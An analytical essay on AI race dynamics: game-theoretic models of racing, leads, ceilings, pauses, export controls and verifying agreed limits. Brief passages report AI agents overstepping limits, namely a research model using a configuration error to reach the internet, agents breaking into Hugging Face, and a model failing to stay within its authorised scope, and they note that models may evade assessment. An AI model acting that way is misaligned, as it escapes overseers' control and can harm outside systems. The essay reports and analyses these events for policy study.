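Suppose racing adds 50 percentage points to a developer's chance of being first and 5 points to the chance of a catastrophe, which the developer values at −100. If being first is worth 100 because the lead is permanent, racing has an expected gain of 50 and an expected loss of 5, for a net value of +45. If being first is worth only 5 because the rival soon catches up, the expected gain falls to 2.5 while the expected loss stays at 5, for a net value of −2.5.

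If the developer discounts the future at 5% a year and the benefits of leading arrive evenly, a lead of T years is worth 100 · (1 − e^(−0.05T)), so a one-year lead is worth about 5. With these numbers, racing breaks even when being first is worth 10, which takes a lead of just over two years. The lead would be worth more if the developer could use it to gain something it would keep after the rival caught up.

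The length of the lead also changes how each side should respond to the other. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of being first if both race or neither does, and a developer that races alone is certain to be first. Racing then raises a developer's chance of being first by 50 percentage points, whatever its rival does. Each developer that races also adds 5 percentage points of risk for both sides.

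| | Lead worth 100 | Lead worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 each | 2.5 each |
| One races | 95 for the racer, −5 for the other | 0 for the racer, −5 for the other |
| Both race | 40 each | −7.5 each |

If the lead is permanent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 40 instead of the 50 they would get if both held back. If the lead is short, each side does better by holding back, even if the other races, so they don't need an agreement.

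These results depend on the risk as well as the prize. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, racing for a permanent lead would only break even. A developer who thinks racing adds half a percentage point of risk, rather than five, would expect to gain 2 by racing even for the short lead.

### Why close rivals may take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI, where safety precautions slow them down. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could develop the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the chance that no disaster follows. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At e = 0.4, for example, a rival's victory would be 40% as bad.

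Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out the payoffs. The winner gets s and each loser gets (1 − e) · s. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is Δ ahead of the next team. That team could just overtake by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. It accepts defeat only if

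(1 − e) · s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

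Convergence can make this race safer or more dangerous, depending on what causes it. Since c measures speed of development, Δ is closer to a time lead than to a capability gap. A ceiling makes the race safer because it makes losing less serious, which lowers e, without changing the time lead. Diffusion shortens the time lead, which makes the race more dangerous if the teams still expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage. Present leads seem to be short because of diffusion, and many people still expect a permanent advantage, so today's rivals may be in the more dangerous situation.

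The table shows a surprising result from the same model about how information affects the average chance of disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. The "known" columns use the formula in Bova and colleagues' paper. The "unknown" columns follow from the same payoffs if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

| Enmity | Two teams, known | Two teams, unknown | Five teams, known | Five teams, unknown |
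|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0% | 67% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 22% | 0% |

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know they are almost level cut nearly all their precautions. Teams that know nothing about where they stand must choose one safety level for every possible gap, and on average they choose a safer one. More teams and more enmity increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions slow teams down a lot and lets each team choose only once.

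Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. This has much the same effect as a ceiling because it reduces what the loser misses out on. If the winner gives away 90%, and a rival considers the causes that receive the money 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.12. Many teams would gain by joining, and they would gain most when the race is most dangerous. But a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, whereas a ceiling would limit its advantage without requiring anyone to trust it.

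### Races between companies

The economists Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) showed that in a race to develop a new technology, a company with even a tiny head start can make its rival give up if the rival can see that it is behind and cannot jump ahead. If the rival can jump ahead, or learns of the leader's progress only after a delay, both may keep competing. In a model by Harris and Vickers (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

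Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared companies that are level with their rivals to companies that have fallen behind. Competition between level companies lowers their profits, so getting one step ahead is valuable. A company that is behind has less to gain from one step, because it may only catch up and have to share the market. Strong competition can therefore encourage innovation among level companies and discourage it among those that are behind.

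A competitor that falls behind in AI might take greater risks instead of giving up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect, though an idealised experiment is limited evidence about companies or governments.

The simplest of the contest formulas discussed earlier, with m = 1, makes it possible to compare the effect of closeness with the effect of a smaller prize. If one side's effort is a times as effective as the other's and the prize is worth V to both, each does best to spend

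V · a / (1 + a)²

When two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends about 8 if one is ten times as effective as the other, and about three times as much, 25, if they are equal. But if a ceiling also cuts the prize's value to 5, equal rivals spend only 1.25 each. In this example, the smaller prize lowers spending far more than the closer contest raises it.

Companies may race hard until the last improvement, because each step before the ceiling can still bring a short period of extra profit. Once they reach the ceiling, they can no longer escape competition by improving their systems.

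### Doubts about the prize

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the benefits and downsides that advocates of racing usually assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and change its payoffs in two steps. The first three columns below give their numbers for one country, and the last illustrates how a ceiling might change them.

| Outcome | Usual case for racing | After adding the risks | After doubting dominance | With a ceiling |
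|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because racing increases several kinds of risk, including loss of control and nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think racing would leave less time for safety research. If AI progress went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in their work, before the next arrived.

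The payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The loser could also steal the winner's model. People generally place AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can resist a determined attack by a powerful state.

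An intelligence explosion might still give one country a large enough lead for a decisive strategic advantage. But the country would gain that advantage only if it kept control of its AI. The very fast progress that would produce the largest lead would also make control harder, so it would be more likely that no country gains the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true in the strict sense, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races. But if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so even a small doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to favour racing. They intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's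 restraint makes the other less likely to race.

A ceiling could give countries a stronger reason not to race. If the loser catches up before the winner can do it lasting harm, being second may be better than joining a race that doubles the danger. In the last column, a country that holds back gets 3 instead of 2.5 when the rival also holds back, and 1.5 instead of 1 when the rival races. Neither country then needs to be sure that the other will hold back.

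### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. In Tan's model, the size of a catastrophe has no effect on a country's decision to deploy AGI first, because both countries would suffer it. The two payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

V is the value of the AGI, S is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is the damage to each side if it is unsafe, and I is the cost of deploying it. The term (1 − π) · D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares them.

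If I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0, leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a positive return only once V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40, so each would rather lead even though both expect a loss. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

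The cancellation holds only if somebody will deploy the same risky system at the same time whatever this country does. Suppose instead that holding back gives a chance q that the rival also holds back, in which case both get 0. With S = 0, deploying is then worthwhile only if

π · V − I > q · (1 − π) · D

At V = 40 and D = 200, a country should hold back if q is above 55%. At D = 400 the threshold is about 28%, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan replies that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. This claim is most plausible in the last days before deployment. A country that is still months or years away has more time to influence its rival.

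The damage also does not cancel out if one system is safer than the other. Tan argues that a country has a further reason to deploy first if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 70% chance, and the damage D is 200, this belief adds 20 to the value of leading. Both countries can believe at once that their own AGI would be safer. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival's AGI would be safer would have a reason to let the rival lead.

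A ceiling would raise S, the follower's share. Tan finds that the suicide region disappears when S reaches

(1 − π) · D / (I + 2 · (1 − π) · D)

which is 0.44 in the example with D = 200. Suppose the leader gets everything until the follower catches up, and the two then share the benefits equally. At a discount rate of 5%, S is above 0.44 if the lead lasts less than about 2.4 years. But if D is 2,000, the follower needs a share of 0.494, and the lead must last no more than about three months. The worse the catastrophe, the closer to equal the rivals must be before the risk restrains them. If the leader had more chips or factories and kept more than half of the benefits, S might never get that high.

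### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when self-interest would lead two countries to stop developing ASI. Each country either pauses, which removes the risk from its own project, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner-takes-all. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed any benefit from winning.

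In the paper's formulas, a country that "pauses" can still win, so the choice is between maximum safety and a faster, riskier effort. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and a higher σ makes the more capable country less certain to win.

For two equally capable countries, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W / 0.15] · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · ½ − 1

It is the better reply to a rival that races if

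C ≥ [0.85 · W / 0.15] · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · ½ − 1

The table gives the lowest value of C that is high enough in each case when σ is 0.1.

| Winner's advantage, W | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Any C | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | Any C | Any C |

If the winner takes everything and C is below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

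When rivals are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time if both race or both pause. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the leader can pause at any value of C, but the country behind races to overtake it unless C is at least 3.9.

A ceiling would lower W by making the winner's advantage temporary. If W fell to 0.1, two equal countries would pause regardless of C. The laggard in the last example would also pause, as long as the leader did. Winning the race would bring too little gain to justify a 15% chance of losing the prize.

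But Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one country develops ASI. They acknowledge that the loser might continue, and under a shared ceiling it almost certainly would. If both countries built ASI by the riskier method, and each had an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%. A ceiling could therefore reduce the reward for winning while increasing the number of systems that might go wrong.

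### Racing with hidden progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies share the risk of outrunning safety research, and each can change its speed at any time instead of choosing once. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the fastest possible speed of AI development. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

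In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters strike is a constant, λ, for as long as the better system is ahead of safety research. The result depends on how λ compares with two limits:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because each company earns more by racing.
- If λ is between that limit and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can sustain themselves.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

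Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one example, which makes the limits 0.5 and 1. The danger in that example is equivalent to a λ of 0.9, so both companies would prefer mutual restraint. But if its rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, and this 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going.

If rivals see each other's progress only after a delay L, the secret lead that makes cheating attractive is (1 − g) · L. In the middle range, restraint can hold only if the delay is no longer than some maximum. In the lowest range, it fails even with a very short delay, and above the upper limit, it can hold with any delay.

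Transparency therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it made disaster more likely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, so a company has less reason to start racing if it expects its rival to notice. Tan expects monitoring to calm rivals while deployment is far away, but to provoke a sprint when one of them gets close. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the people who receive the information still have time to act on it.

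Fudenberg and Koh's model has no ceiling, since profits keep growing with capability. Near a ceiling, further capability would add little profit, so α would fall. If α fell to 0.5 and β to 0.25, the limits would be 0.125 and 0.25, and a λ of 0.9 would rule out perpetual racing. A secret lead would also be worth less because it would fade as the rival reached the ceiling.

Lowering β alone has the opposite effect. If a rival's capability barely hurts a company's profits, with β at 0.1 and α still at 2, the lower limit rises to 0.95, so a λ of 0.9 is too small to sustain restraint. When both companies profit from greater capability, becoming less hostile doesn't give them a reason to slow down.

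A ceiling would also give safety research a chance to catch up. Suppose the ceiling is ten units above the starting point and g is 0.5. Companies that race reach the ceiling after ten units of time, and safety research reaches it after twenty, which ends the danger. Without a ceiling, the danger would last as long as the companies kept racing. A ceiling therefore makes racing less disastrous, but it could also make companies more willing to accept the risk.

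### Beliefs about a permanent prize

Developers decide whether to race before anyone knows how long the winner's lead will last. Suppose a developer expects the lead to be either permanent and worth 100, with probability b, or short and worth 5. In the first example, racing was worthwhile only if being first was worth more than 10. The expected value of being first is 100b + 5(1 − b), which exceeds 10 if b is more than about 5.3%. On those numbers, a developer who is 90% sure that its rival will soon catch up should still race.

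The threshold rises quickly with the size of the catastrophe. If the loss is 500 instead of 100, b must exceed 47%, and if it is 1,000, racing is not worth it even when the developer is certain of a permanent lead. People who agree about the ceiling can therefore still disagree about racing if they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be or how much racing increases its probability.

One developer that overestimates the value of a lead can leave both worse off. Suppose the lead is worth 5, but one of two equal rivals is sure it is worth 100. That developer races alone, expecting 95, and gets 0. Its better-informed rival holds back and gets −5. If neither had raced, each would have had 2.5. In models where coming second is worse than joining the race, the better-informed rival would race too.

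Racing can also create the threat that seemed to justify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that it may persuade a rival that the winner really will gain a decisive strategic advantage, or that mutual restraint is impossible. In July 2025 they did not think an AGI race had begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Two governments can end up racing for a permanent advantage that does not exist if each takes the other's spending as evidence that it does.

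## What can be done with a lead that will not last?

A developer that expects rivals to catch up can still use its lead for work whose benefits last longer. It can make its own systems safer, earn money, influence the rules for everyone, or help others prepare for attacks that rivals' AI will soon make possible. But the best American developers are usually only weeks or months apart, which is enough time for only some of this work. A long delay for safety would require rivals to slow down as well.

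### How much safety work can a lead pay for?

Suppose a developer is seven weeks ahead and stops for two weeks to fix a security problem. If its rivals carry on as before, it will still be five weeks ahead when it resumes. If the work takes six months, or 26 weeks, the developer will end up 19 weeks behind. The table shows what happens if the rivals slow down too.

| Length of pause | Rivals at full speed | Rivals at half speed | Rivals at quarter speed |
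|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 weeks ahead | 6 weeks ahead | 6.5 weeks ahead |
| 6 weeks | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 5.5 weeks ahead |
| 26 weeks | 19 weeks behind | 6 weeks behind | 0.5 weeks ahead |

If rivals make some of their progress by copying the leader, slowing down would shrink the leader's lead by less than the table shows. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. This argument is stronger for delays in releasing models than for pauses in training, because a developer that stops training also gives up its own progress.

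Safety work can stay useful long after the lead has gone, but only if rivals adopt it. A better method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment gives no protection against a rival that builds equally capable agents seven weeks later and doesn't use the method. The leader therefore has to finish the work and persuade its rivals to use it before they catch up.

### Money, influence and defences

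Revenue from a lead falls once customers can buy an equally good model elsewhere, so the leader has to turn its lead into something durable before then. It can buy chips, build data centres or sign long contracts. It can also sell shares while investors still value its lead, and keep the money after rivals catch up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, ten days after releasing new models.

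*Influence over standards* is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting to lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good safety practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. He thinks this works for any company but best for the one in the lead. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that being ahead makes rivals race harder towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

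There is some evidence that other companies will follow a leading company's example. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon promised the same. But OpenAI had its own reasons to make that promise after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and either company could drop a voluntary practice that became expensive. A law or treaty is more likely to outlast the lead, but the leader has to secure it while others still want something the leader can offer. A rival that expects to catch up in a year may prefer to wait and negotiate as an equal.

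*Defences* have the clearest deadline. Suppose the leader's model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers can fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after seven months, 300 flaws will still be open. If the maintainers could fix 150 a month, none would be left. Helping them work faster could therefore be worth more than a slightly longer lead. The fixes will last after the lead has gone, although new software will bring new flaws.

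### What happened when developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, except that the developers had no formal agreement. He added that cynics saw other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut costs before a stock market listing.

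OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, warned the software's maintainers and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Since other developers may use the same open-source software, rivals could get some of the benefit.

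Eleven days may not have been enough to find every vulnerability. Three weeks later, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

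It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from any of this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause, but must have trained it earlier. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 11 days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, which is too small to detect because the scores are uncertain by about three points either way. The shelved release probably helped rivals more than the pause did, because customers could not buy a model that OpenAI had withheld. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November.

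Anthropic seems to have lost more from an earlier delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay was still under way in early December, so nobody could yet measure what Anthropic would lose by waiting.

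Outsiders also have little way to check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still takes the change of plans to be real, because Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in an October legal filing, where a false statement would have been risky. Evaluators with the access that Anthropic has promised could check such claims in future.

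### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic has also written a lead into its safety rules. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the earlier version, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, makes this promise depend on competitors.

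The new promise applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Such a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it does not yet have one, it will hold back from building or releasing models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

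Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer may achieve little by pausing alone. If the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Under the clause, a developer has to delay for safety work only while its lead is "significant". Anthropic gives no figure for this, but suppose it means four weeks. If its rivals kept going, a developer seven weeks ahead would then have to delay for at most three weeks, even if the safety work was unfinished.

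Anthropic separately promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which convergence makes more likely. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the policy change accepts that the old policy gave the impression of a binding commitment, but says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

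### Asking for a year or two

Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the whole industry should slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive people in any serious way. Researchers can now study these problems directly, and he believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

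According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, better testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

No company has a lead that long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, even using the whole American lead over China would rarely provide more than a year.

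Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to then seek an agreement with China. The companies' agreement might need exemptions from competition law. In November he also proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait. Tech Trenches criticises this wait because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

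Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project considers the plan inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A temporary lead helps with this approach because the country that is ahead can pause first without immediately falling behind.

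Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety work will take. If it takes one year, the American lead might cover most of that time, but if it takes ten, even doubling the lead would make little difference.

Neither government has welcomed a slowdown. President Trump opposed it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

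### Can export controls lengthen a lead?

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China overtake it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, along with stronger protection against model theft and distillation.

The best evidence for controls is that computing power still matters a great deal. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that a 16-fold American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The lead would be nearly the same at Gundlach and colleagues' growth rate of 14-fold a year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one, which would produce a lead of about 10 months at that rate.

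By the same calculation, even a new restriction severe enough to halve China's compute would lengthen the lead by only about three months. American companies would lose only about three months of their lead if they gave up half their own compute. ChinaTalk uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead.

Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, despite the shortage of chips. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of what would otherwise be a 13-month gap, so stopping it could help the American lead as much as cutting China's compute to a quarter or less. Anthropic believes new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning is less effective against distillation in coding, because customers can still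 see the files the model edits and the tests it runs.

The controls are not the only reason for the 13-month lead, since American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. The controls' effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. Controls that lengthen the lead now could also shorten it later if they push China to build a stronger chip industry.

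Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than a few months of research, because more compute can run more AI researchers and workers. But export controls make an agreement on joint restraint harder to reach, since China has less reason to trust a country that is trying to keep it behind.

### Would an agreed limit act like a natural ceiling?

An agreed limit on capability would let followers catch up with the leader, as a natural ceiling would, but a developer can break the agreement.

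A developer gains most from breaking an agreed limit when everyone else complies. Suppose ten developers have all reached the limit and one secretly continues for six months. If the other nine have stopped, it is now six months ahead of all of them. If one of the others has done the same, the first developer has no lead over that one, and if all ten have, nobody has gained a lead. At a natural ceiling, developers gain nothing by continuing, so nobody has to watch for cheating.

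Verification can remove most of the reward for cheating even if it is imperfect. If inspectors discover the cheating after one month and the other developers can restart immediately, the cheat gains a lead of only about one month. Inspectors have to catch a cheat before it can turn its lead into a lasting advantage, which becomes harder as AI progress speeds up. Governments might threaten to sabotage a cheat's data centres, but they would still need to know who was cheating.

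A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to check, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it weakens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms multiply the effect of compute by 2.8 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, training a forbidden model would take about 1/170 as much compute after five years. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller projects, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

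A limit on capability itself avoids this problem but depends on tests. Amodei suggests checkpoints, where the developer of a model that reaches a certain level must provide evidence that it is safe before advancing it further. The ceiling would rise as safety improves. However, a developer could hide its best model from the testers, and powerful models may evade assessment.

A leader may accept a limit on the speed of AI development more readily than a ceiling on capability, while a follower has more to gain from a ceiling. Suppose the follower is one generation of models behind. If both must wait 90 days between generations, the follower stays one generation behind, but if both must stop at the same capability level, it catches up.

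An agreed ceiling also creates a problem when it ends, because the rivals would start again with no lead and none could pause for even two weeks without falling behind. They would therefore need to finish their most important safety work while the agreement still held.
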